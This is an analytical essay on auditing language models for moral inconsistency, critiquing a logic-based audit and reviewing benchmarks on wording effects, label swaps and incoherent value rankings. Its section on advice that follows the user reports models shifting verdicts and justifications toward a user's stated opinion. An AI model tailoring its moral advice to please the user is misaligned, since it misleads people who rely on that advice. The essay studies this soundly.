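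In the example about dismissing an employee, one answer was that dismissal "may be the only morally correct option" if the company values strict adherence to its policies. The other was that it is crucial to explore alternatives before making a final decision. Nokhiz and colleagues derive a conflict by adding the premise that upholding the policy implies not exploring alternatives. This premise appears in neither answer, nor in their table of formulas. A manager could explore the alternatives, find that none will work, and dismiss the employee. The first answer is also conditional, and neither answer states that the company does value strict adherence.

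The results table also gives Llama a score of zero for the dismissal scenario under virtue ethics, so either this example is not a conflict or the table omits it. Counting it would raise the total from 19 to 20.

**The dementia case.** Llama wrote in one answer that the moral correctness of the choice depends on motivations and consequences. In another, it wrote that correctness depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother, and on considering long-term effects. Let $m$ be "the decision is morally correct", $b$ "motivations and consequences form the basis of the decision", and $w$ "you weigh honesty against harm and consider the long term". The translators wrote

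$$m \leftrightarrow b \qquad\text{and}\qquad m \leftrightarrow O\,w,$$

which together imply $b \leftrightarrow O\,w$. Nokhiz and colleagues object that this equates a description with an obligation, and that the two are not identical in meaning.

A biconditional is true whenever its two sides are both true or both false, even if they differ in meaning. Here both sides can be true, and all eleven formulas for the two answers can be true together. In one situation where they are, you lie, the lie is compassionate and right although it undermines your mother's trust, and you have considered everything you ought to consider.

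The biconditionals are also a poor translation of "depends on". Whether a picnic goes ahead depends on the weather, but this doesn't mean that it goes ahead if and only if there is weather. Llama's answers list some factors that affect the verdict, but not which verdict each one favors. A user might want to know that the account of what matters keeps changing, but this isn't a contradiction, particularly as the two accounts overlap.

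### The seven pairs behind the 78%

The dementia example is one of the seven deontological conflicts that make up the headline figure. The others are no stronger.

| Answers compared | Reported conflict | Why they don't disagree about the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, all three pairs | Each answer names different things that the verdict depends on. | All of these things can matter. |
| Mistral, first and second | One calls her right to the truth essential. The other says that telling the truth may be seen as a duty. | A duty may also be seen as a duty. |
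| Mistral, first and third | One cites a universal duty of truthfulness. The other makes the verdict depend on individual values. | The first answer also ends by saying that the balance depends on circumstances and values. |
| GPT-OSS, first and third | One says that strict Kantian ethics forbids any lie. The other says that Kantian ethics can permit this one. | Both answers defend the lie. |
| GPT-OSS, second and third | One describes a strict rule of always telling the truth. The other says that Kantian ethics can permit this lie. | Both put the mother's well-being before strict truthfulness. |

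The formulas in the first Mistral pair are compatible in most logics of possibility. One answer became the claim that respecting the mother's right to the truth is obligatory, and the other became the claim that, under certain conditions, telling the truth is possibly obligatory. In these logics, whatever is true is also possible, so the stronger claim supports the weaker one.

The second Mistral pair involves Ross's distinction between a prima facie duty and a duty proper. Mistral wrote that deceiving the mother goes against the duty to tell the truth, and that this duty has to be balanced against her emotional well-being. The duty is therefore one consideration against the lie. The translators wrote that, given the duty, deceiving her is forbidden, an overall verdict that Mistral never gave.

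Among the seven, only the GPT-OSS pairs have formulas that come close to a contradiction. In one answer, the lie is forbidden if a strict Kantian ethic applies. In the other, it is permitted if a Kantian ethic applies to a patient who can no longer decide for herself. Anyone who accepted Kantian ethics and both formulas would contradict themselves about this patient. But GPT-OSS's answers didn't endorse Kantian ethics. They mentioned the strict view and then explained why a compassionate lie was defensible, so at most they were inconsistent about what Kantian ethics permits. The second GPT-OSS pair also needs the assumption, which Nokhiz and colleagues state openly, that the strict rule in one answer is the Kantian view in the other.

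GPT-OSS therefore favoured the same course in all three answers, and the audit scored two of its three pairs as contradictory.

These spurious conflicts arose because the translators made "depends on", "essential" and "goes against" too strong. Most of the models' sentences were hedged remarks about a single case. The models rarely asserted bare principles such as "Lying is wrong", so the conflicts don't come from the mistake in the nine-line derivation, where the auditor turned that principle into "Every lie is wrong".

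The mistake of translating a rule with exceptions as a strict rule does occur elsewhere in the appendices. In an answer to a virtue ethics prompt, GPT-OSS wrote that truth is "generally required" but that a compassionate lie to this patient can be justified. This is a general rule with an exception, much like A1 and A3. The translators defined "generally required" as $\Box O\,t$, which means that telling the truth is necessarily obligatory. A checker that applied this definition could have derived a contradiction from a single sensible answer. The mistake did not affect the results, because Nokhiz and colleagues compared answers with each other and did not check each answer by itself.

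The translators also turned conflicts between duties into contradictions. In the second deontological answer on dementia, GPT-OSS wrote that a strict rule of truthfulness would conflict with the principle of protecting the mother from distress. In the translation, a contradiction follows if both duties hold. This rules out moral dilemmas by definition, though GPT-OSS hadn't claimed that they are impossible. Another formula goes further and makes it contradictory for someone to lie when they have a duty to tell the truth, which, taken literally, means that nobody ever breaks that duty.

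Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts only approximate the three schools and may contain unintended cues. They also acknowledge that translation into logic may lose nuance, particularly when answers contain ambiguity, hedging or implicit reasoning. Both warnings are fair, but the second applies to most of the evidence for the 78%, because almost every answer in the dementia set is hedged. The paper still presents that figure as a rate of contradiction.

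### Conflicts that look real

The best candidate among the reported conflicts comes from GPT-OSS's answers to the dismissal scenario under utilitarianism. The first prompt mentioned that an exception would save the employee's family from financial ruin. GPT-OSS answered that letting the employee stay can be morally correct, given rigorous safeguards and transparent reasoning. The third prompt mentioned that keeping the employee might weaken discipline. GPT-OSS answered that dismissal was the ethically sound choice and that even an exception made out of compassion would undermine trust.

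Allowing for exceptions doesn't reconcile these answers, because the third answer explicitly rules out an exception for this employee. A general rule about dismissal alone might have allowed one.

GPT-OSS's answers can still be defended in two ways. They might mean that dismissal is better but keeping the employee is acceptable, or the harm mentioned in the third prompt might have changed the verdict. But the harms in the two prompts can both occur, so an auditor could describe both in one prompt and ask for a single verdict. If that verdict were that the employee may stay, the claim that dismissal was the sound choice would have to be withdrawn.

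Nokhiz and colleagues probably found a real conflict here, but their argument for it is weaker than the evidence in the answers. GPT-OSS wrote that an exception "requires a careful institutional commitment" to upholding the rule in other cases. The translators turned this requirement into a guarantee by writing a formula in which the commitment necessarily exists if the company makes the exception with safeguards. Nokhiz and colleagues then contrasted this guarantee with the damage to fairness predicted in the third answer. Comparing the two verdicts would have shown the conflict more convincingly.

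Llama's utilitarian answers on the hospital contain a less certain case. One answer calls it questionable to put the children's well-being before the lives that the clinic could save. Another says that funding the children's wing is morally correct because it puts vulnerable people before statistical efficiency. "Questionable" doesn't mean "wrong", and Nokhiz and colleagues had to treat it as close to "forbidden" to get a formal contradiction. But someone who flatly calls a decision correct doesn't seem to find it questionable. The first answer also describes funding the wing as a utilitarian choice, which is odd because the wing helps fewer people, while the second presents it as the alternative to calculating.

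Mistral's utilitarian answers on the hospital, by contrast, conflict only in translation. One was that the decision raises questions about relieving suffering now "versus" saving lives later. The translators wrote this as an exclusive "or", meaning the director must prioritize exactly one of the two. The other was that the decision reflects a balance between compassion and rationality, which was then treated as a contradiction. But people often weigh one thing "versus" another because they want to balance them.

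The audit also missed reversals. In the deontological set on the library, Llama's first answer described favouring the busy branches as more defensible than spreading the money evenly. Its second answer said that expanding only the busy branches could be a form of systemic discrimination and recommended spreading the money evenly. Its third answer favoured the busy branches again, but Nokhiz and colleagues recorded no conflicts. This may not be a strict contradiction, since an option can be "justifiable" even if another is better. But the reversals would matter more to a library manager who wanted advice than any of the seven dementia pairs.

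The clearest reversal is between two answers that the audit never compared. In the deontological set on dementia, GPT-OSS wrote that putting rigid truth-telling above the mother's well-being would be morally questionable. In the utilitarian set, it wrote that telling her the truth is the morally preferable choice, even if it brings a painful reminder. Both prompts asked about telling the truth, and both described the same mother, illness and lie.

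Nokhiz and colleagues left out comparisons between schools because different theories are expected to disagree. But the prompts didn't name a school, and both answers surveyed several theories before giving an overall view. A change of theory also doesn't explain the reversal well, because GPT-OSS was more willing to accept the lie after a prompt about duty and more attached to the truth after a prompt about happiness. Exceptions can't explain it either, because no generalization is involved. With only one answer to each prompt, we can't tell whether the wording caused the change or whether GPT-OSS would also have varied if asked the same question twice.

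### Abstract values and judgements on cases

An audit can avoid these translation problems by comparing ratings instead of formulas. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave language models two questionnaires from moral psychology. Both are based on moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgements to a few basic values such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority.

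The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks about values in the abstract, such as how relevant unfairness is to deciding whether an act is right or wrong. The Moral Foundations Vignettes describe particular acts, such as a student copying a classmate's answers in a final exam, and ask how wrong each one is on a scale from 1 to 5. Nunes and colleagues used 68 vignettes that other researchers had validated in both the United States and Brazil. They call a clash between answers to the two questionnaires *hypocrisy* and a clash between answers within one of them *inconsistency*.

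Nunes and colleagues began with four models, but Gemini Pro and Llama 2 didn't produce valid results, which left GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both from 2023. Compared with human respondents, these two were reasonably consistent within each questionnaire, but the researchers found contradictory and hypocritical behaviour across the questionnaires.

MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of tests like this one, reports the gap using $R^2$, the share of the variation in one score that another score predicts. The models' abstract values predicted between 1% and 10% of the variation in their judgements on the vignettes, compared with between 17% and 38% for people. So even people's stated values left most of the variation in their judgements unexplained.

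Exceptions could explain some of these mismatches. Asking whether a consideration is *relevant* is close to asking about one of Ross's prima facie duties, so a high rating for fairness doesn't imply a severe verdict on every unfair act.

The vignettes leave little room for this defence, however. Each is meant to involve a single moral foundation, and nothing in the exam story excuses the student. If a respondent rates fairness as highly relevant and then rates the copying "not at all wrong", no obvious exception explains the two answers. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. Nunes and colleagues would also call someone a hypocrite for condemning the student but not a runner who takes a shortcut to win a marathon. That charge is usually fair, but an auditor should ask whether the respondent sees a relevant difference between the two cases.

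A greater worry is that a low $R^2$ may not show hypocrisy in a language model. People differ in how much they value fairness, so researchers can check whether those who value it more also judge cheating more severely. But repeated answers from one model may differ only by chance. Suppose a model always rates fairness highly and always condemns cheating, with small random changes between runs. Its verdicts match its values, but the random changes in one score wouldn't predict those in the other, so $R^2$ would be close to zero. A low $R^2$ is good evidence of hypocrisy only if the model's stated values vary by more than chance. If they don't, an auditor learns more by checking whether the model severely judges violations of the values it rates highly.

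Nunes and colleagues also give an everyday example of hypocrisy that depends on an added premise. They argue that if someone says minimising harm is the most important thing in morality but later turns out to oppose gun control, others might reasonably call this person a hypocrite, because the purpose of gun control is to prevent harm. But if the person believes that gun control doesn't achieve that purpose, the two views are consistent and the dispute is about facts. The vignettes mostly avoid this problem because they describe acts whose wrongness doesn't depend on a disputed prediction.

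### Answers that change after a follow-up

*TrolleyBench*, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a model keeps to its position during a series of questions. The model is given a moral dilemma and then answers yes or no to clarifying and contradictory follow-ups. The benchmark has two measures, an Ethical Consistency Index and an Inconsistency Score based on entropy, which measures how evenly answers are divided. DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Small, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1-mini showed "middling levels of ethical consistency", according to the abstract. The benchmark also includes human answers for comparison.

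Exceptions can explain a changed answer when the follow-up adds a morally relevant fact. Suppose a model says yes to diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, then says no when told that the five could easily step off the track. The new fact removes the reason for diverting the trolley, so the model should change its answer. An auditor who counted this as a contradiction would be treating moral reasoning as monotonic, meaning that new facts never overturn a conclusion.

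Exceptions to a rule can't explain a contradiction when the follow-up question adds no new details. If the model approves of diverting the trolley and then agrees that diverting it would be wrong in exactly the same situation, it has given opposite verdicts on one act. A follow-up such as "So is it always right to sacrifice one person to save five?" is an intermediate case. A yes could mean only that this is generally right, and a later refusal to kill a patient for their organs would then seem to contradict a strict principle that the model had not endorsed.

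Entropy can't separate these cases. If a model says yes with frequency $p$, the entropy of its answers is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This score is 0 when every answer is the same and reaches its maximum of 1 when half are yes and half are no. A model that answers ten identical questions at random will tend to score close to 1. A model that follows a sensible principle will too, if the facts of ten different questions justify five yeses and five noes. The score is a fair measure of inconsistency only when the questions it pools describe the same facts. Human answers to the same questions help, because if people change their minds at the same follow-ups as the model, the new facts are a likely explanation.

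## Does allowing exceptions excuse every inconsistency?

Reading moral rules as allowing exceptions removes many false contradictions, but it might remove the real ones too. Suppose a system says that lying is wrong and then approves of the car dealer's lie about the brakes. It can call that lie an exception, and it can do the same for any other lie it approves of, because a rule with unlisted exceptions doesn't limit how many there can be.

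### A rule that rules nothing out

With $L(x)$ for "x is a lie" and $W(x)$ for "x is wrong", the sentence "Lying is wrong, except when it is not" becomes

$$\forall x\,\bigl[L(x) \rightarrow (W(x) \vee \neg W(x))\bigr].$$

This is true whatever lies are like, and it would be just as true of honest statements. If A1 ("Lying is wrong") means no more than this, it is empty, so no verdict on any lie can contradict it.

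Reiter's default logic seems to support the objection, because a verdict entered as a known fact never contradicts a principle entered as a default, however outrageous the verdict. The tolerance test can reject a set of rules, but it wouldn't flag someone who holds that lies are normally wrong and excuses every lie they hear about.

If a system condemns one dealer's lie and approves of another's, its defender can reply that the two cases must differ somehow, without giving a principle that separates them. An audit that always accepted this reply would pass every system, because anyone can easily make a set of claims consistent by adding qualifications, as Queloz (2025) points out in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*. His example is Ptolemy's model of the universe, to which astronomers added more and more epicycles (extra circular motions) when it didn't fit what they saw.

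### What an exception has to explain

Pietroski's answer is a condition he developed with the philosopher Georges Rey for laws that hold "other things being equal". Under this condition, a lie counts as an exception to A1 only if some independent factor explains why it isn't wrong. Pietroski therefore calls such laws "far from tautologous".

His formula alone doesn't rule out every bogus exception, since it requires only that the explaining factor be something other than being a lie. Someone could define an "exempt" lie as one that isn't wrong, then cite exemption to explain every exception. But exemption explains nothing, because the only evidence for it is the verdict it was supposed to explain. Whether the formula excludes such cases therefore depends largely on what counts as an explanation.

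Pietroski notes that a real interfering factor can usually be detected by evidence other than the exception it explains. In one of his scientific examples, biologists expect a gene for a useful trait to become more common, but it sometimes becomes rarer because organisms tend to inherit it together with a gene for a very harmful trait. Biologists can look for the harmful trait in the organisms themselves, without relying on the useful gene's decline.

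Moral explanations have consequences for other verdicts, even though they don't predict observations. If a fact excuses one lie, it should normally count in favour of similar lies, and often in favour of acts that aren't lies. An auditor can ask the AI system about these other cases.

### A good excuse and a bad one

Suppose a system holds that Ana's lie to the attacker was an exception because it protected the victim. Anyone can check whether the lie protected the victim without first deciding whether it was wrong. For the same reason, the system should judge a neighbour more leniently for breaking a promise in order to protect the victim, or for leaving false footprints to mislead the attacker. But that reason does not excuse Ana for lying to her landlord the next day about who broke the window. The exception is a good one if the system gives these verdicts, but the system needs a further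 explanation if it condemns the false footprints.

Suppose the system condemns the dealer's lie about the brakes but approves of the same lie from a second dealer. When the auditor asks why, it answers that this was a special case in which honesty wasn't required, which only repeats the verdict. When pressed, it adds that the second buyer was in a hurry. That fact is separate from the verdict, so the auditor can test it by asking about the first dealer again, this time with a buyer in a hurry. If the system still condemns the lie, the hurry didn't explain the difference, and the system must find a better explanation or withdraw one of its verdicts.

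A system could keep promising to explain its exceptions and never do so. People do this too, sometimes with good reason, since we can sense that two cases differ before we can say how. An unexplained exception is therefore not yet a contradiction, but it isn't a successful defence against the charge of inconsistency either. The more exceptions a speaker leaves unexplained, the less reason we have to think that the rule guides their verdicts.

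### Two verdicts need a relevant difference

The need for an explanation also limits how far exceptions can excuse a pair of verdicts. Suppose a system condemns lie $a$ and approves of lie $b$.

1. Since both are lies, some further fact about $b$ must explain why $b$ isn't wrong.
2. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are alike in every morally relevant respect. Then the same fact is true of $a$, and nothing about $a$ outweighs or cancels it that isn't also true of $b$.
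3. So the explanation of why $b$ isn't wrong applies equally to $a$, and $a$ isn't wrong.
4. But the system condemned $a$.

Both verdicts can therefore be right only if the cases differ in a morally relevant way. Even particularists such as Dancy can accept this *relevant-difference test*, because they think the force of a consideration changes only when something else in the situation differs.

The test doesn't determine which differences are relevant, and people often disagree about that. Some differences, though, are only in the conversation, not in the case being judged. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, accept that moral reasoning is defeasible. You should normally keep a promise to meet a friend for coffee, but not if you learn on the way that your child has had a medical emergency. They argue, however,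 that a model's verdict shouldn't depend on irrelevant remarks, the user's own moral opinion, or how the user arranges the reasons. They compare a model that changes its verdict because of these things to one that claims 3 + 1 = 4 but 1 + 3 = 5.

A system that changes its recommendation when a question is reworded is not necessarily inconsistent. The new wording may describe a slightly different situation. The system may also treat both options as acceptable, as a doctor who can save only one of two equally needy patients might choose either. Opposite recommendations contradict each other only if recommending one option implies that the other is worse.

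### Yes, no and the wording of the question

If a law must either allow a practice or forbid it, "Should the law allow this?" and "Should the law forbid this?" are about the same decision. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that language models lean towards answering no, so rewording a question can reverse their advice. A model that answers no to both questions about the law has recommended opposite policies. An exception can't explain this, because the practice is the same in both questions.

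*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments. The first compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people on 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices at work, and 9 problems in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group. The second used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas, with 474 more people. The models again tended to answer no, while people's answers stayed relatively stable.

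A third experiment used stories from a Reddit forum, "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers asked about both doing something and not doing it. 404 Media, a technology news site, reports that people's yes and no answers differed by only 4.6 percentage points on average. These pairs are weaker evidence of contradiction than the questions about the law, because a model that clears the writer of blame either way may be treating both choices as acceptable.

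The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting would help more people. Psychologists call this omission bias. It may lead to bad advice, but it isn't inconsistent in itself. Many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so for them the difference between acting and not acting is morally relevant.

The last experiment traced both biases to chatbot training. They appeared in the version of Llama 3.1 that its developer had trained further as a chatbot, but not in the version without that training or in Centaur, a version that researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. The changed answers are therefore less likely to reflect subtle moral distinctions.

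### Paraphrases, labels and points of view

*SaGE* covers far more questions but measures consistency less directly. It used a language model to paraphrase 10,000 moral questions and collected answers to 50,000 questions from each of 11 models. A language model then summarized each answer as a "rule of thumb", and the score depended on how similar in meaning the rules were across paraphrases. Higher scores mean more consistency. The best score was 0.681, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4.

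A low score needn't mean that a model contradicted itself. Suppose it condemns the dealer's lie twice, once because buyers deserve the truth and once because bad brakes kill people. The two rules differ enough in meaning to lower the score, even though the verdict is the same and both reasons are good.

Such doubts apply less to *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025), because the models had to choose between two labelled options. Oh and Demberg repeated an earlier study by Takemoto in which language models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. With 50,000 scenarios and a small Llama 2 model, they got almost the same results as Takemoto. But when they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model's decisions changed, often to the opposite. Swapping the two labels also made a notable difference. A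 label isn't a fact about the crash, so changing it can't justify an exception.

Oh and Demberg also found that Takemoto's data distributed the victims' characteristics unevenly between the labels. If "Case 1" more often spares the elderly, a model that tends to choose "Case 1" whatever it describes will appear to prefer sparing the elderly. With balanced data, some of the models had no significant preference on several characteristics and seemed to choose at random. An auditor therefore needs to check that a model has preferences before asking whether they are consistent. In scenarios without a dilemma, the models were highly accurate however Oh and Demberg worded the prompt.

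A model's verdict on an ordinary moral question can depend heavily on how the story is told. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then made 129,156 judgements about who was at fault in the rewritten posts. Minor edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is hardly more than chance, because the models disagreed with themselves 4–13% of the time when they judged an unchanged post again. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's special vocabulary, changed 24.3% of verdicts.

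The relevant-difference test gives different results for different edits.

| What changed | Could it justify a different verdict? |
|---|---|
| The weather, place or time of day, where it doesn't matter to the story | No |
| The story moves from the first to the third person | Not by itself, though it may change what a reader infers about the people |
| The writer adds that most people they asked thought they had overreacted | Perhaps a little, as evidence of how others see the conflict |
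| The writer admits to having reacted this way before | Yes, because it is a new fact about the writer |
| The other person turns out to have done this kind of thing before | Yes, because it is a new fact about the other person |
| The model must explain its verdict before giving it | No |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva designed the additions about past behaviour as persuasive cues, and they are likely to persuade. But a model that blames someone more for a repeated fault is responding to a reason. The 24.3% is also open to more than one reading, because the models may treat the point of view as a clue to the social setting. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten stories and judged that all of them kept the central moral conflict, which rules out the simplest explanation but not this one.

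Verdicts that change with the instructions are harder to excuse. Two prompts that asked for the same kind of verdict, but differed in such things as whether the explanation came first, produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time, well below what we would expect from the models' chance variation. This figure may still overstate the problem for typical posts, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose a sample with equal numbers of four verdicts, and the verdict that nobody was at fault was the most likely to change. Some changes were also small, such as moving from "the other person is at fault" to "nobody is", where the writer is not at fault in either case.

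### Advice that follows the user

Tennant and colleagues tested newer models in longer conversations. They ran 48,000 simulated conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The conversations covered 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face. In every conversation the user asked whether to do something and gave at least one reason for it and one against.

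In some conversations the simulated user also said "I think I should" or "I think I should not". The models' judgements shifted towards the user's view by up to 6.5% on average. Reversing the order of the reasons changed 13–22% of judgements, depending on the model, and spreading the reasons over two messages instead of one changed 10–24%. The models did ignore irrelevant remarks about the weather.

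As a control, some users added a relevant fact. If the model advised exposing a resort's unethical practices, for example, the user might reply that they had no WiFi and were leaving in two hours. A sensible adviser could change its advice after hearing that, and an audit shouldn't penalize a model for doing the same. But the user's reasons are the same in either order, so changing the order can't justify an exception to any rule.

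The best defence of the models is that the dilemmas had no obvious answer. A model that rated the two options equally might choose either, and a small nudge could determine which. Some of the changes may also be due to chance. Tennant and colleagues used the most repeatable settings, but note that a model's answers can still vary. Even so, a user who receives one-sided advice can't tell that the reasons were evenly balanced, and may rely on it more than they should.

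The models changed their reasons as well as their verdicts. Tennant and colleagues call it *moral deliberative sycophancy* when a model adapts its justification to the user's opinion. A fluent explanation of an exception therefore doesn't answer the emptiness objection if the model would have defended the opposite verdict just as fluently for another user. The explanation also has to hold for other cases and other users.

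### Rankings that fall as an option improves

Exceptions are even less likely to excuse inconsistent rankings. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a model that prefers one option to another still does so when the first option improves. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an option ordered from worst to best. In the lowest version on one ladder, a person feels a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes. In the middle version, the person is simply happy, and in the top version they are happier than ever before.

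The models compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving an alligator from death, 20 times each. Let $p_1$ to $p_7$ be how often a model chose each version over one alternative, from the worst version to the best. The model passes if

$$p_1 \leq p_2 \leq \dots \leq p_7,$$

so that improving an option never makes the model choose it less often. On average the models passed 59.5% of the time, according to the online summary of *Incoherent Values?* One of them, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, chose ordinary happiness over the alligator less often than mild happiness, and the greatest happiness less often than the second greatest.

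When the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they preferred the higher one 97.3% of the time, so they nearly always accepted the order that their other choices violated. Ajayi and colleagues had also removed 46 ladders after another model, GPT-5.5, checked whether each step was a clear improvement. Both facts weaken the possible defense that extra happiness isn't always better, perhaps because overwhelming joy is exhausting.

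In the worst case, this makes the preferences circular, so that whichever option the model ends up with, it prefers another. For example, a model might usually choose mild happiness over the alligator, the alligator over ordinary happiness, and ordinary happiness over mild happiness.

However, not every failure is circular. A model that chooses one version over the alligator 90% of the time and the next version 85% of the time fails, although it usually prefers both. Ajayi and colleagues describe the test as deliberately unforgiving, and one small dip in six steps is enough to fail it. If every step had the same independent chance of a dip, a dip at only about 8% of steps would produce a pass rate of 59.5%. The test can also be too lenient, since a model that never chooses any version of an option passes. Forced choices also prevent a model from answering that happiness and alligators are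 too different to compare.

Scores also varied widely across the 16 model settings, from 80.1% for one setting of Claude Opus 4.6 to 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5, which predicts text without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. When allowed to reason before answering, GPT-5.4 rose from 41.3% to 58.6%, and its smallest version, Nano, rose from 25.3% to 58.2%. If moral exceptions explained the reversals, we wouldn't expect reasoning to remove so many of them.

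### How much consistency should we demand?

Ajayi and colleagues want consistency because trust depends on it. If you can't predict a system's choice in one situation from its choice in a related one, you can't rely on it in untested situations. Nokhiz and colleagues similarly hold that internal inconsistency puts a model's epistemic integrity in doubt. But a system could be predictably cruel, so Ajayi and colleagues also require its values to be reasonable, meaning that they fall within the range a pluralistic society can accept.

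Few evaluations check whether a model's moral verdicts are both reasonable and consistent. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. 52 of the papers compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, such as the majority view of human judges. Only 28 assessed consistency, and 10 assessed whether verdicts were reasonable. Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to assess reasonableness and consistency instead of using reference answers, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions and those questions have no single correct answer.

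Stenseke and colleagues think researchers ask for too much moral consistency. They argue that recent benchmarks may do harm by treating it as an unqualified good. They consider consistency desirable, but think a model may depart from it if recognizable moral or contextual reasons justify the departure and the model makes those reasons transparent.

Stenseke and colleagues' norm doesn't excuse the models that changed their decisions when "Case 1" became "(A)", because the new label provides no moral reason. Their criticism applies to an audit that penalizes a model for changing its advice in response to a medical emergency. It also applies to the view behind *SaGE* that models should show they can follow moral rules consistently before exceptions are considered. An auditor can't tell whether a model follows "Lying is wrong" consistently without knowing which lies the rule was meant to cover.

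The deeper disagreement is about morality itself. Queloz distinguishes consistency from coherence, which also requires truths to support each other. Geography is coherent. If New York is east of San Francisco, then San Francisco must be west of New York, so someone who has lost one fact can often recover it from the others. Queloz follows philosophers who believe in many conflicting values, and argues that moral truths largely don't support each other in this way. Language models therefore can't fill gaps in their moral training as they might fill gaps in geography, and people should leave less of their practical deliberation to these models.

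If Queloz is right, an auditor shouldn't expect a few principles to generate all of a system's verdicts, or fault the system if they don't. The relevant-difference test still works, because it compares only cases that are alike in every relevant respect and doesn't require different cases to fit a common theory. But the kind of trust that Ajayi and colleagues describe would be harder to earn, because even if all of a system's verdicts were right, a user could infer little from them about its verdict on a new kind of case.

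## How can an audit avoid spurious findings and still catch real ones?

An auditor can prevent most spurious findings by asking the AI system what its general statements mean before translating them. To keep the real findings, the auditor has to fix the facts of each case, so that an unmentioned difference can't explain two opposite verdicts. This takes many more questions than collecting answers alone, but simple arithmetic shows why it is worth the trouble.

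### How false alarms outnumber real findings

Suppose an audit compares 1,000 pairs of answers, of which 5% truly conflict. The checker catches 90% of the real conflicts and wrongly flags 10% of the other pairs. (These figures are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that conflict | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Pairs that don't conflict | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All pairs | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

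The checker is right about 90% of the pairs of each kind, yet 95 of its 140 findings are false, because there are 19 times as many consistent pairs as conflicting ones. The audit would also report a conflict rate of 14% instead of 5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula. If $\theta$ is the true rate, $q_1$ the share of real conflicts that the checker catches and $q_0$ the share of consistent pairs that it passes, the flagged share is

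$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta) = 0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.14.$$

A stricter procedure that wrongly flags only 1% of consistent pairs but catches only 70% of real conflicts would produce 35 true findings and about 10 false ones. An auditor who publishes the results should prefer it, even though it misses 15 conflicts instead of 5. A developer who can examine every flag by hand might prefer the looser procedure.

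### Questions to ask before translating

1. **Ask how strong each generalization is.** If the system says that lying is wrong, does it mean always, normally, or only that being a lie counts against an act? This prevents the auditor from turning "Lying is wrong" into "Every lie is wrong", or one consideration into an overall verdict. Because some models lean towards yes or no, the auditor should also ask the reverse question, "Could a lie ever be right, all things considered?" If the system answers "always" to the first question and "yes" to the reverse, the auditor can't yet record a strict rule.

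2. **Ask for exceptions in a conversation that doesn't mention the cases.** A system that has already approved of Ana's lie can tailor an exception to fit. An exception named beforehand makes a prediction about her case, which the verdict can then confirm or refute.

3. **Hold the facts of each case fixed.** The auditor writes each case once, pastes the same text into every question about it, and names the act ("Ana's lie") instead of calling it "this". Otherwise a change in the facts can look like a change of mind. Even the tone matters. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in scenarios with little ambiguity. An auditor who wants to test the effect of tone can follow van Nuenen and Sachdeva, one of whose prompts adds a claim of innocence by the narrator but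 forbids any change to events, actions or outcomes. Asking for each verdict several times, in separate conversations, also shows whether the system has a settled view or is choosing at random.

### From answers to findings

4. **Mark each rule strict or defeasible.** Only a rule that the system called exceptionless becomes a strict formula. Considerations and overall verdicts get different predicates. Marking the rules also prevents the opposite mistake, in which an auditor excuses a speaker who really did mean "always".

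5. **Produce several independent translations.** Trained coders often disagree, so one translation is weak evidence of what the system meant. The translators should not see the verdicts, since someone who knows them may choose a formula that clashes with them without meaning to. If the translators are language models, they should be different models. Amrollahi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 was poor at locating its own translation errors. When Claude Opus 4.6 took over that job, while GPT-5.2 still did the translating and repairing, the share of rules that passed the check rose from 83% to 91% for traffic law and from 79% to 95% for wildlife law.

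6. **Put each formula back into plain language and ask the system to choose.** Independent translators can still share a habit, such as reading generics as universals. The auditor should use fixed wording, with "without exception" for strict rules and "normally" for defeasible ones, and show the rival versions side by side, because "Every lie is wrong" can sound right on its own.

7. **Run the tolerance test on the rules, then check the verdicts.** Testing the rules first prevents the auditor from blaming a verdict for a clash between the rules. The auditor then adds the facts and verdicts and looks for a contradiction with the strict rules. A verdict that merely departs from a defeasible rule goes on a separate list of exceptions to explain. Stenseke and colleagues likewise sketch a benchmark that would leave room for legitimate inconsistency.

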